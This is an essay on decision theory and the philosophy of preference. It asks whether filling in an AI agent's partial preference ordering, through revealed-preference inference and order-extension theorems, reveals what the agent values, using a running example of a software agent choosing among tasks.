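# Whether the completed preference ordering of an AI agent reveals what it values

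## What would it mean for an ordering to reveal what an agent values?

A preference ordering ranks options by how much an agent prefers them. Economists have long tried to recover such rankings from what people buy. Researchers now do something similar with AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to carry out a task, and with language models, the text-producing programs that many of these agents run on. Their interest is partly practical, because if an AI system ranks outcomes in a stable way, someone who has the ranking may be able to predict what the system will do in untested situations, and perhaps also identify its goals.

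An observer usually sees only a fraction of an agent's comparisons. Three hundred outcomes make 44,850 pairs, and the agent may have no view at all about some of those pairs. So somebody fills in the rest to get a complete ordering, and sometimes calls the result the agent's values. Whether this is justified depends a good deal on what "preference" and "values" mean. Both words have several senses, and switching between those senses makes the argument look much easier than it is.

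### Options, orderings and numbers

Suppose an AI agent that works for a software company has three options and time for only one: auditing a system for security holes (A), fixing a bug (B) or copy-editing a manual (C).

Logicians usually start from weak preference and define other preference notions in terms of it. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when it ranks x at least as high as y. The agent's preference relation is the set of all pairs for which this holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains how two further notions follow from this relation. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when both hold. An indifferent agent has therefore ranked the two options as equal, which is different from not having ranked them.

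A preference relation counts as a complete ordering when it meets two conditions:

- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

An agent has a preferential gap when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Such an agent fails the completeness condition, and how bad that is depends on the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), completeness is fairly compelling when the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when someone has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

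Suppose the agent's ordering is A ≻ B ≻ C. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options, such as 3 for the audit, 2 for the bug fix and 1 for the copy-editing. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. Hausman (2023) argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that "maximising utility" means only going as far up one's own ranking as one can, and that utility is not a special good that anybody seeks.

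The numbers 100, 2 and 1 describe the same ordering as 3, 2 and 1, which becomes a problem when an option involves chance. Suppose the company offers the agent a choice between the bug fix for certain and a coin flip between the audit and the copy-editing. With 3, 2 and 1, the coin flip averages 2, the same as the bug fix. With 100, 2 and 1, it averages 50.5, far above the bug fix. The agent is the same in both cases, so these averages can't show which option it prefers.

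Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences over lotteries to get numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. In our example, we assign 0 to the copy-editing and 1 to the audit. We then offer the agent a choice between the bug fix and a lottery that yields the audit with probability p and the copy-editing otherwise, and vary p until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.6, the bug fix gets the number 0.6, because the lottery's probability-weighted average, called its expected utility, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest average, so this one would choose the bug fix over the coin flip between the audit and the copy-editing, which is worth 0.5.

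On this richer scale, the distances between options are meaningful. The bug fix, for example, lies 60 per cent of the way from the copy-editing to the audit. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, so multiplying every score by 10 and adding 5 gives scores of 5, 11 and 15 that represent the same preferences. The scale also doesn't show how good an agent finds any option in absolute terms. Two agents might rank every option and every lottery the same way, even though one finds the top option wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad.

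### How choices came to stand in for preferences

The idea of inferring a preference ordering from choices comes from economists' study of what people buy. *The Road to Rationalization*, by the historian of economics D. Wade Hands, describes two stages that came before it. In the 1870s, economists explained purchases by the pleasure buyers expected from them. Around the 1930s, their successors dropped pleasure, which nobody could measure, and kept only rankings of better and worse.

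Paul Samuelson thought this did not go far enough. In the opening of a 1938 paper he complained that even the most modern analysis still contained "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and that economists could not know a consumer's indifferences by introspection any more than they could know utility. He proposed to begin with what anyone can record, which is what a consumer buys and at what prices.

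Say a shopper buys basket x on a day when basket y would have cost no more. Economists then call x "revealed preferred" to y. If the shopper is consistent, she will buy y only on a day when she can't afford x. Freed from prices and baskets, this is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if an agent chooses x when y is available, it does not choose y from another menu that contains x. (Some versions let an agent accept several options from one menu as equally good. There the agent may accept y from the other menu, but only if it accepts x as well.)

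The software agent would break the axiom if it picked the audit from the full list of three tasks and then, the next day, picked the bug fix from a list of just the audit and the bug fix. If its choices from every possible menu respect the axiom, then exactly one complete and transitive ordering generates them. But the number of possible menus grows quickly with the number of tasks. Three tasks make four menus with at least two tasks on them, and ten tasks make 1,013.

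Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's axiom in 1950 and showed that the new approach had the same implications for consumer demand as the ordinal utility theory it was supposed to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Although the revealed preference programme set out to abolish utility, economists today often fit a utility function to the choices they have observed and use it to infer choices from menus they have not observed. Filling in an AI agent's ordering from a sample of its choices relies on the same kind of inference.

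### Two readings of "preference"

Samuelson's successors disagree about what a preference is. On the behavioural reading, it is a summary of choices, or of dispositions to choose, so preferring audits to bug fixes just means picking audits when both are available. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical form of this reading in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". On the mental reading, a preference is an attitude that explains the choice. In Hausman's version, which is about the most exact, a preference is a comparison that the agent makes from its own point of view, taking in everything it regards as relevant to the choice.

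Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. People sometimes defend the behavioural reading on the grounds that choices are the only evidence available, which Dietrich and List say confuses the two. Even if choices are all anyone will ever observe, one could still hold that they are evidence of preferences rather than the preferences themselves. Dietrich and List note that the word "revealed" itself suggests this.

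On the behavioural reading, the claim that the ordering reveals what the agent prefers is close to a definition. The ordering summarises what the agent picks, and there is nothing behind the picks that it could misdescribe. It can still make wrong predictions about menus that nobody has yet put to the agent. Completeness also follows almost automatically, because if the agent must always pick something, its picks rank every pair.

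On the mental reading, the same sentence is an empirical claim, which could be false even of an agent whose choices are perfectly orderly. The agent may be picking without evaluating anything, or it may have reasons to hide what it wants. The chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* notes that it is an open question whether behaviour expresses an inner state or serves some hidden strategic end. Completeness isn't guaranteed either, because an agent can be forced to pick between two options without having judged either at least as good as the other.

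An example from the economist Amartya Sen, retold by Dietrich and List, shows how much the readings can differ. A polite dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. When offered only the medium and small apples, he takes the small one. This violates the weak axiom, since he first chose medium with small available and then small with medium available, and no ordering of apples fits these choices. The guest would take the largest apple at home, but at the table he avoids it out of politeness. One could restore consistency by letting him rank apples together with their context ("the largest one left on the plate"), or one could say that he likes large apples and follows a norm of politeness. Both accounts fit the choices equally well, and on a strict behavioural reading there is no further fact about which is right. Dietrich and List think there is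 such a fact, and that better evidence, such as the guest's own account or his choices in new situations, could reveal it.

On the behavioural reading, preferences cannot explain choices. Beck's example is a diner who orders the vegetarian dish. If her preference for vegetarian food is just her choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she chose it". Most philosophers and decision theorists favour the mental reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have recently defended the behavioural one for use in empirical economics.

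Some adherents of the mental reading class machines with plants and institutions, as things that have no states of mind but whose behaviour can pass for choice. Functionalists are more permissive. They hold that something is a preference because of the role it plays, chiefly in motivating action. Dietrich and List argue from this role and leave aside what, if anything, having a preference feels like. On this view, an AI agent has preferences if something in it plays that role, and we don't have to settle first whether the agent is conscious.

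### Three things "values" can mean

"Values" is an even less precise term. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) observes that "value" can be a placeholder for many things in discussions of what AI should be aligned with, and distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values proper. Gabriel is writing about the people AI is meant to serve, but the term is just as imprecise when applied to the AI system itself. "This agent values security audits" could mean at least three different things.

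Saying that an ordering reveals that an agent values audits may mean that a model that gives audits a high score predicts the agent's choices better than rival models do. The philosopher Don Ross, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would not treat this as just a way of speaking. He thinks revealed preferences pick out something real as long as they help explain and predict behavior in ways that nothing else already does.

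It may instead be a claim that some state inside the agent represents audits as worth doing, or otherwise favours them, and guides its choices. This applies the mental reading of preference to values. It goes further than prediction, because a scoring rule can predict an agent's behaviour very well without resembling anything inside it.

The speaker may instead mean a final value, which the agent has if it cares about audits, or the security they bring, for their own sake. Even a correct account of the state that guides the agent may not show whether it has such a value. Suppose the agent favours audits because it expects them to earn it a better rating. Audits then rank high in the state that guides it, but it would stop favouring them if they no longer improved its rating.

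None of these is the same as what is good for the agent. Hausman gives the example of a voter who prefers that one party win the Senate but correctly believes that the result won't affect her own interests. In 1977, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists gave a person a single ordering and expected it to show what is in his interest, how well off he is, what he thinks ought to happen and how he in fact behaves. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" The same kind of question arises when someone treats an AI agent's completed ordering as a statement of its values.

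### From choices to values, link by link

The full inference goes from choices to a partial ordering, then to a completed ordering, then to a utility function, and finally to values. Each step requires something that the previous step did not provide.

1. A partial ordering is a transitive preference relation that may contain gaps. To get one from choices, the observer has to add that the picks express comparisons at all, and not a habit of taking whatever comes first on the list. The agent would also have to pick the same way again, and to see the options roughly as the observer describes them. And since a single pick looks the same whether the agent had a preference, was indifferent or had a gap, the observer needs some way of telling these apart.

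2. A completion keeps every preference in the partial ordering and fills every gap. Suppose the record settles that the software agent prefers both the audit and the bug fix to the copy-editing, and settles nothing between the audit and the bug fix. The completion has to put one of them ahead or declare them level. Somebody must supply that verdict, along with a reason to think that it belongs to the agent and not to whoever drew up the ordering.

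3. Turning a completion into a utility function costs nothing if the options are finite in number and only their order matters. If the sizes of the numbers are to mean anything, more has to come in, typically a ranking of lotteries that is orderly enough for a representation theorem to apply. (Such a theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some utility function.)

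4. What it takes to get from a utility function to values depends on which values are in question. For the predictive sense, the function has to forecast choices in situations that played no part in fitting it. A guiding state requires evidence that something in the agent does the work that the numbers describe. For final values one must also separate what the agent wants as an end from what it wants as a means, and both of these from its beliefs about what leads to what. A researcher could have excellent evidence for the first of these claims and hardly any for the last.

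## Can choices show that an agent has no preference?

Completeness holds automatically on the behavioural reading of preference, but on the mental reading it is a substantial claim that economists have struggled to justify. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, points out that the nineteenth-century theory had an explanation: if every good delivers some amount of the same pleasure, a person can compare any two goods by comparing the amounts. Economists later gave up on pleasure but kept the assumption that people can rank everything, leaving it without a justification. Rationality doesn't obviously justify it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgments an agent actually makes but doesn't require it to make one about every pair of options.

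### Where gaps might come from

An agent may have several standards and no fixed way to weigh them against each other. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as a collection of complete orderings, one for each of her priorities. If she has to say whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or her mother, her concern for numbers favours the strangers and her concern for family favours her mother, and she may reach no verdict. If she has to choose between sparing an old sandwich and sparing a plastic bag, none of her priorities favours either. Flanigan and Si call the first state conflict and the second indifference. A forced choice doesn't show which state she is in. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

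Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, rely on the instability of people's answers. They count someone as preferring one option only if she leans the same way over a reasonable stretch of time and when irrelevant details change. By that definition, human preferences are plainly incomplete. In one experiment they describe, psychologists asked about two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who simply chose, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people had to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. The two methods should agree if people arrive with a settled comparison. (One could also say that people had a definite preference each time and that the question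 changed it, so the result depends partly on how stable a preference has to be.)

Missing data about an agent's preferences is different from a gap in the preferences themselves. If nobody has asked the software agent to compare the audit and the bug fix, the observer's ordering lacks that comparison even though the agent may have a firm view. More questions would supply the missing data, but they wouldn't fill a gap in the agent's own preferences.

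### The small-improvement test

Suppose the software agent prefers neither the audit (A) nor the bug fix (B). To find out whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, we can offer a slightly better bug fix (B+), which adds a short note for users and which the agent prefers to B. If the agent was indifferent between A and B, this small improvement should make it prefer B+ to A. If it still has no preference between A and B+, it was not indifferent, so it has a gap.

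In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh traces the argument to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. The philosopher Ruth Chang's version compares a career as a lawyer with one as a philosopher, with the details chosen so that neither seems better. An extra $1,000 in salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one.

The test depends on transitivity, in three steps:

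1. Suppose that B+ ≻ B and that B ~ A. Then B+ ≽ B and B ≽ A, so by transitivity B+ ≽ A.
2. Suppose that A ≽ B+ as well. Since B ≽ A, transitivity gives B ≽ B+, which contradicts B+ ≻ B.
3. So A ≽ B+ is false, and the agent strictly prefers B+ to A.

An agent that doesn't prefer B+ to A can't have been indifferent between B and A. Since it preferred neither, it has a preferential gap between them.

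Raleigh objects that the argument works equally well in reverse. If we assume completeness, an agent that prefers neither A nor B must be indifferent between them, and if it also doesn't prefer B+ to A, its preferences are not transitive. So the observations show only that the agent violates one of the two conditions, and we need some other reason to conclude that the violated condition is completeness. Raleigh also mentions experiments by Messerli and Reuter, which suggest that most people would violate transitivity in cases like these.

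I think an observer has a partial answer, because she can check transitivity elsewhere.

If the agent's firm preferences never form a cycle, a gap in its preferences is a more plausible explanation than a failure of transitivity that appears only where the agent seems torn, though this does not prove that the gap exists.

Two rival explanations keep both conditions. One is that the agent's preferences are vague. "Prefers" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. If this is one, nothing settles whether the agent prefers the audit, and it would be a mistake to say that it doesn't. *The small improvement argument* (2008), by the philosopher Nicolas Espinoza, objects that the test cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability.

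The other is that the agent doesn't know its own preferences. Donald Regan, whom Raleigh cites, thinks that a fully rational person in Chang's example would conclude only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. Suppose the bug fix is worth 10 to the software agent, the fix with the note 10.1, and the audit something between 8 and 12. The agent can then be sure it prefers B+ to B without knowing how A compares with either. But ignorance alone doesn't produce the pattern. If the agent acts on a best estimate of exactly 10 for the audit, it will still choose B+ over A because of the note for users.

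In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences. They admit that this view may seem absurd, but derive it from a principle about the logic of comparatives. If they are right, every apparent gap in an agent's preferences must have some other explanation, perhaps one of these two.

### What a gap looks like in a record of choices

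The test as stated assumes that we already know when the agent lacks a preference. An observer has to work that out from its picks, and repetition helps. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe a pattern that, applied to the software agent, looks like this:

- Offered A and B, it picks each half the time.
- Offered A and B+, it picks each half the time.
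- Offered B and B+, it always picks B+.

If the agent had a complete ordering and varied its picks only between options it ranked equal, it would rank A equal to both B and B+ but rank B+ above B, which no transitive ordering allows. A gap in its preferences between A and each version of the bug fix explains all three results.

An agent that ranks every option can still seem to have no preference between some of them if it fails to notice small differences in value. Suppose it scores a fix (B) at 10, an audit (A) at 11 and an improved fix (B+) at 12, but notices only differences greater than 1.5. It will pick at random between A and either fix, and always take B+ over B. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that in several standard models of noisy choice, including one with a threshold like this, the agent behaves as if it were maximising an incomplete preference relation. A second improvement to the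 fix can distinguish this threshold from a deeper conflict. If B++ is noticeably better than B+, it must score above 13.5, so it is noticeably better than the audit too. An agent with no exchange rate between security and working software might still be undecided between B++ and the audit.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. Ok and Tserenjigmid's criteria for indifference and indecision depend on whether an agent ever picks an option, not on how often. If occasional mistakes lead the software agent to pick every option from every menu at least once, its record formally fits indifference among all three. The observer therefore has to decide which picks to dismiss as errors. She also cannot treat every inconsistency as a gap in the agent's preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets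 with uncertain payoffs. Only 20 of them chose in a way that exactly fitted some well-behaved utility function.

### Eliaz and Ok's axiom

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) reject the common belief that preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They replace the weak axiom of revealed preference with a less demanding one. Both axioms apply to an agent that can accept several options from a menu.

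Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, the agent must accept an option if it has elsewhere accepted that option when at least one of the options it now accepts was available. Eliaz and Ok's weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority requires this only if, for each option the agent now accepts, it has elsewhere accepted the option in question when that one was available.

Suppose the software agent accepts both options when offered A and B, both when offered A and B+, and only B+ when offered B and B+. When offered all three, it accepts A and B+. These choices break the weak axiom, because the agent accepted B when A was available, but now accepts A and rejects B. They satisfy Eliaz and Ok's axiom, because the agent has never accepted B when B+ was available.

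An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or undecided. It is indifferent if both options compare in the same way with every other option. Any option it prefers to one, it also prefers to the other, and any option it ranks below one, it also ranks below the other. Suppose an agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, but prefers a third option, B+, to B and not to A. That agent is undecided between A and B. Its choices can show this only if they include an option like B+, because when only A and B are on offer, an undecided agent that accepts both looks indifferent.

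Few experiments let people pick more than one option. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) let 282 subjects choose several gift-card bundles from each menu. One treatment forced them to choose, and another allowed them not to.

### Intransitive choices that do no harm

An agent with a gap can also pick B over A on Monday, A over B+ on Tuesday and B+ over B on Wednesday. Economists usually regard such circular choices as irrational, but Mandler disagrees. In an earlier chapter, *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), he argues that rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both. If preferences are judgments about one's own welfare, a rational person may lack some of them. Defining preferences as choices makes them complete, but the choices a person makes without such a judgment needn't be transitive.

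*Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post on the chapter, describes a woman who always chooses a scooter over a car. She can't settle how much comfort is worth in environmental terms, so she sometimes chooses a bike over a scooter and sometimes a car over a bike. If she swapped her scooter for a bike and then the bike for a car, she would end up with something she likes less than what she had. She avoids these swaps if she keeps what she has whenever she can't compare it with the alternative. Mandler considers this a sensible safeguard for people with incomplete preferences. Whether AI agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation this way is a separate dispute.

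*Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, applies the same idea to the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The paper attributes the effect to a conservative policy for acting on incomplete preferences, whereas psychologists usually attribute it to a special dislike of losses.

Reluctance to switch may be a sign of a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose the software agent declines A while working on B, and declines B+, an improved version of B, while working on A. Indifference between A and B would explain the first refusal but not the second. Switching costs could explain both, so an observer would have to remove those costs or know how large they are.

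### Paying to postpone

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, proposes that a person is undecided between two options exactly when she would strictly prefer to postpone the choice. Danan tested this by offering subjects choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit in the first of two sessions or wait until the second. To rule out people who waited only because they didn't mind either way, Danan checked whether subjects would still wait when committing early earned them a little extra money. Enough subjects still waited for the data to show a significant violation of completeness.

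*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports a similar result for people who departed from the standard model by deferring choices. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than rational choice did.

Willingness to pay to postpone a choice is an imperfect test of whether someone lacks a preference. Someone who has a preference but hasn't yet worked out what it is would also pay for time to think. And someone who does lack a preference has no reason to pay if she is certain that more thinking won't help.

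### Is not choosing just another choice?

Counting "not choosing" as a choice does not remove the gaps in an agent's preference ordering. If the software agent takes neither the audit nor the bug fix, the observer can add "do nothing" to the ordering above both tasks, but the two tasks remain unranked against each other. If the company then removes the option of doing nothing, the observer still cannot predict which task the agent would take.

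A gap in an agent's preferences and a tie lead to different predictions. Suppose the agent has picked the audit (A) over the bug fix (B) in about half of its choices between them. An observer who records a tie should expect the agent to pick B+, the bug fix with an added note for users, over A every time. An observer who records a gap can expect it to keep picking A in many of those choices. A company that added the note to get the bug fixed would want to know which observer was right.

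The objector could include the menu in each option's description, as with the dinner guest's apples. That restores completeness, but any choices would then fit some ordering, and the ordering could not be used to predict what the agent would pick from a menu it had not yet chosen from.

A single forced choice is equally consistent with a preference, indifference, or a gap in the agent's preferences. Danan points out that whatever an undecided person picks from a pair, she could also have picked if her preferences were complete. The same is true of a language model that must choose one of two options.

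Asking an agent to choose once from every pair may not reveal where it lacks a preference. Suppose the software agent chooses alphabetically when it has no preference. It picks the audit over the bug fix, with or without a note, and it picks the bug fix with a note over the bug fix alone because it prefers having the note. An agent that also preferred the audit to both versions of the bug fix would make the same three choices.

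## How is a partial ordering extended to a complete one, and what does the extension add?

An observer who has worked out an agent's partial ordering can always extend it to a complete one. Szpilrajn (1930) proved this for orderings without ties in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*. Every such partial ordering has a complete and transitive extension that keeps all of its comparisons. The proof shows that the new comparisons don't come from the agent.

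### Filling one gap at a time

Suppose the agent has a gap between two options, x and y. We can fill it in either direction, say by ranking x over y. Transitivity then requires any option at least as good as x to rank above any option that y is at least as good as. This step adds all of these comparisons and no others.

Adding the step from x to y could fail only by creating a cycle, a chain of comparisons that leads from an option back to itself and includes a strict preference. The partial ordering had no cycles, so a new one would have to use the added step and then return from y to x through old comparisons alone. By transitivity, the partial ordering would then already have ranked y at least as high as x, but the step was added only because x and y had not been compared.

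So the enlarged ordering is transitive, keeps everything the old one contained, and has at least one fewer gap. Repeating this step eventually removes every gap. For 300 outcomes, this takes at most 44,850 rounds, one for each pair.

Kenneth Arrow stated the version of Szpilrajn's theorem that allows ties in 1951 without proving it, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, gives a shorter proof, which groups options between which the agent is indifferent, orders the groups by Szpilrajn's original theorem, and then gives each option its group's rank. A completion in this sense must keep strict preferences strict. Otherwise an observer could complete any ordering by declaring all the options tied, since a tie is compatible with every judgment of the form "at least as good as".

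If the set of options is infinite, filling gaps one by one may never finish. The proof in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) therefore starts with all the partial orderings that extend the original one. If some of these form a nested series, each containing the one before, their union is also a partial ordering that extends the original. Zorn's lemma then guarantees that at least one extension cannot be extended further. This extension has no gaps, because the step above could fill any gap and so extend it.

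Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to pick one element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Some form of that axiom is unavoidable here. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, accordingly describes the theorem as not constructive: it guarantees that a completion exists but doesn't produce one. None of this affects an agent with a finite list of outcomes. (Anyone who distrusts the argument can consult Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, who wrote out the version with ties for a computer to check.)

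### Choice data that are not yet transitive

Szpilrajn's theorem starts from a transitive ordering, and a raw record of choices often isn't one. Sometimes the record only lacks a comparison that transitivity requires. If the software agent prefers the audit to the bug fix and the bug fix to the copy-editing, but nobody has offered it a choice between the audit and the copy-editing, the observer can add the preference for the audit herself.

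Other records cannot be extended to a complete, transitive ordering, even though they contain no cycle made up entirely of strict preferences. Suppose the agent strictly prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and is indifferent between C and A. Then B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A, so any transitive ordering must rank B at least as high as A, which contradicts the strict preference for A.

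Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that a record of comparisons has a completion if and only if it contains no cycle with at least one strict preference. Economists call the absence of such cycles Suzumura consistency. The condition is necessary because a completion would have to keep the whole cycle, and no transitive ordering can. It is sufficient because the observer can first add every comparison that follows from a chain of recorded ones. If the record is consistent, this gives a transitive ordering without overturning any strict preference, and the theorem for orderings with ties then guarantees a completion.

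When a record fails the condition, no completion preserves every comparison in it. The observer must then overrule some of the agent's recorded comparisons before filling any gaps.

### What all the completions share

Where the proof added a comparison putting x over y, it could have put y over x instead. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, use this to show that a partial ordering is exactly the intersection of its completions, meaning the set of comparisons on which they all agree. For each pair x and y that the partial ordering leaves unranked, one completion puts x over y and another puts y over x. Any comparison shared by all the completions must therefore already be in the partial ordering.

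David Donaldson and John Weymark proved the same for orderings with ties in 1998. A corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) confirms that, even with ties allowed, an observer can fill any chosen gap with a strict preference in either direction. Arrow had already gone further, showing that if an agent leaves a whole group of options unranked against each other, any ranking of that group fits into some completion. Ten such options can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways, all compatible with the agent's preferences.

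An observer therefore learns nothing new about an agent by completing its ordering. She already knew the comparisons that all the completions share, and the rest depend on which completion she picked. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) makes the point in terms of prediction: if an observer assumes only that preferences are complete and transitive, the data determine a new comparison exactly when a chain of observed comparisons already connects the two options.

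Someone who receives only the completed ranking of 300 outcomes also can't tell which comparisons the agent made and which somebody added later.

### Four tasks and six completions

Suppose the software agent can do an audit with a written report (A) or without one (A-), and a bug fix with a test (B) or without one (B-). It prefers A to A- and B to B-. It has a gap between each audit and each bug fix, which makes four gaps. Leaving ties aside, there are six completions, written here from best to worst:

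- A, A-, B, B-
- A, B, A-, B-
- A, B, B-, A-
- B, A, A-, B-
- B, A, B-, A-
- B, B-, A, A-

The six completions all rank A over A- and B over B-, as Dushnik and Miller's result implies, but they agree on no other pair. A ranks above B in three of the six and above B- in five.

The difference between three and five arises because some added comparisons force others. Putting A over B- forces no others, but putting B- over A also forces B over A, B- over A- and B over A-. That settles all four gaps, so only one completion puts B- over A.

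The agent's partial ordering can be recovered from just two of its six completions, the one that ranks both audits first and the one that ranks both bug fixes first, because they order every pair the agent left unranked in opposite ways. All six completions together yield the same partial ordering, and so does any selection that includes those two. So even if we model the agent as a collection of complete orderings, as Flanigan and Si model a person, we can't tell from the partial ordering whether its real standards are security and working software, or whether it has any standards at all.

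### Is "five of six" evidence of a preference?

The count gives every completion equal weight, and nothing in the agent's preferences supports that, so it doesn't show that the agent probably prefers A to B-, or leans that way. *An efficient data structure for counting all linear extensions of a poset* (2017) describes a fast way to calculate how likely one element is to come before another in a random completion, but this probability also assumes that each completion has the same chance.

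An observer might instead think that the agent has a hidden ordering that puts either security or working software first, and consider the two equally likely. She would then give A an even chance of beating B-. If she allows ties, there are thirteen completions, and A is strictly above B- in eleven of them. The agent has the same two preferences in every case.

Changing the list of options can even reverse the result. Suppose the observer adds four audits, each more thorough than A and preferred to it, and the agent has a gap between each of them and both bug fixes. B- now stands above A in 15 of the 28 tie-free completions, a majority, although the agent's attitude to A and B- has not changed.

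The count also makes sense only if the agent has a ranking of the two options that is missing from the observer's data, because otherwise there is nothing to guess. Equal weights are one rather arbitrary way of guessing that ranking.

Equal counting is appropriate when it describes how the rankings are produced. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) treats observed rankings as random completions of a hidden partial order. If every completion is equally likely and there are no errors, the best estimate of the hidden order is the set of comparisons on which all the observed rankings agree, and this estimate approaches the true order as more rankings are observed.

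Suppose the software agent has to rank all four tasks repeatedly, and each time fills the gaps in its preferences by choosing one of the six completions at random. After twenty rankings, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the only comparisons they all share are A over A- and B over B-. The agent will also have put A above B- in roughly five rankings out of six, without preferring it. An observer who saw only that frequency might well record a strong preference with some noise. Keeping only the comparisons that every ranking shares would usually avoid this error, but a single slip that put A- above A would then remove a genuine preference from the estimate. The paper's model therefore allows for noise.

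### Ways of picking one completion

In practice an observer usually wants one ordering, so she needs a rule for choosing it.

She could fill the gaps arbitrarily, for example alphabetically or by drawing a completion at random. *Sampling of multiple variables based on partial order set theory* (2019) uses a single random completion as one of two ways to rank items for a statistical sample. That may be good enough for sampling, but an arbitrary completion is useless as a description of an agent, because a second draw, or new names for the tasks, could reverse any comparison the agent hadn't made itself.

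The paper's other method ranks each item by its average position across all completions, which doesn't depend on names or luck. Listing every completion is computationally hard, so in large cases researchers estimate the averages by sampling. In the four-task example, A and B both have an average position of about 1.7, and A- and B- both have 3.3. The rule therefore ties A with B, ties A- with B-, and places A above B- and B above A-. The agent made none of these four judgments. The average also has the same problem as counting. Once the four better audits join the list, B- averages 6.0 and A about 6.4, so B- moves ahead of A.

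Statisticians more often fit scores to the choices. They give each option a score, assume that a bigger difference in score makes the higher option more likely to be chosen, and pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Researchers who study language models use much the same method. Its advantage is that it works even when choices contradict each other, whereas no exact completion exists if they violate Suzumura's condition.

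The fit is less reassuring when the ordering has gaps. Suppose the company offers the software agent every pair equally often. The agent always takes A over A- and B over B-, but splits its choices evenly whenever it chooses between an audit and a bug fix. The best-fitting scores put A level with B and A- level with B-, as the average positions do. They imply that the agent will choose A over A- three times in four, although it always does, and A over B- three times in four, although it does so only half the time. The fit replaces two firm preferences with weaker preferences across four pairs. Comparing these predictions with the record would reveal the error, but the scores alone look like an ordinary utility function.

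Observers can also place further requirements on the completion. Andrikopoulos lists several properties that economists have wanted completions to keep, such as continuity, which roughly means that very small changes in an option don't cause sudden changes in preference. Such a requirement can settle comparisons that transitivity leaves open.

Caradonna and Chambers give an example with fruit. Someone prefers an apple in one day to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana in one day. Nobody has asked which fruit the person prefers today, and ordinary completions go either way. Now assume stationarity, which means that delaying both options by the same number of days never changes the ranking. Suppose a banana today were at least as good as an apple today:

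1. By stationarity, a banana would be at least as good as an apple when both arrive in one day, and also when both arrive in two days.
2. The person prefers an apple in one day to a banana in two days, which would be at least as good as an apple in two days.
3. The person prefers an apple in two days to a banana in one day, which would be at least as good as an apple in one day.
4. So an apple in one day would be better than itself.

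Every stationary completion must therefore rank the apple first today. In an earlier paper, *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, Caradonna and Chambers (2023) stress that neither transitivity nor stationarity alone yields such conclusions. Their later paper gives a general procedure for finding all such conclusions. The procedure also works for many other assumptions of the same form, including the main one behind expected utility for lotteries.

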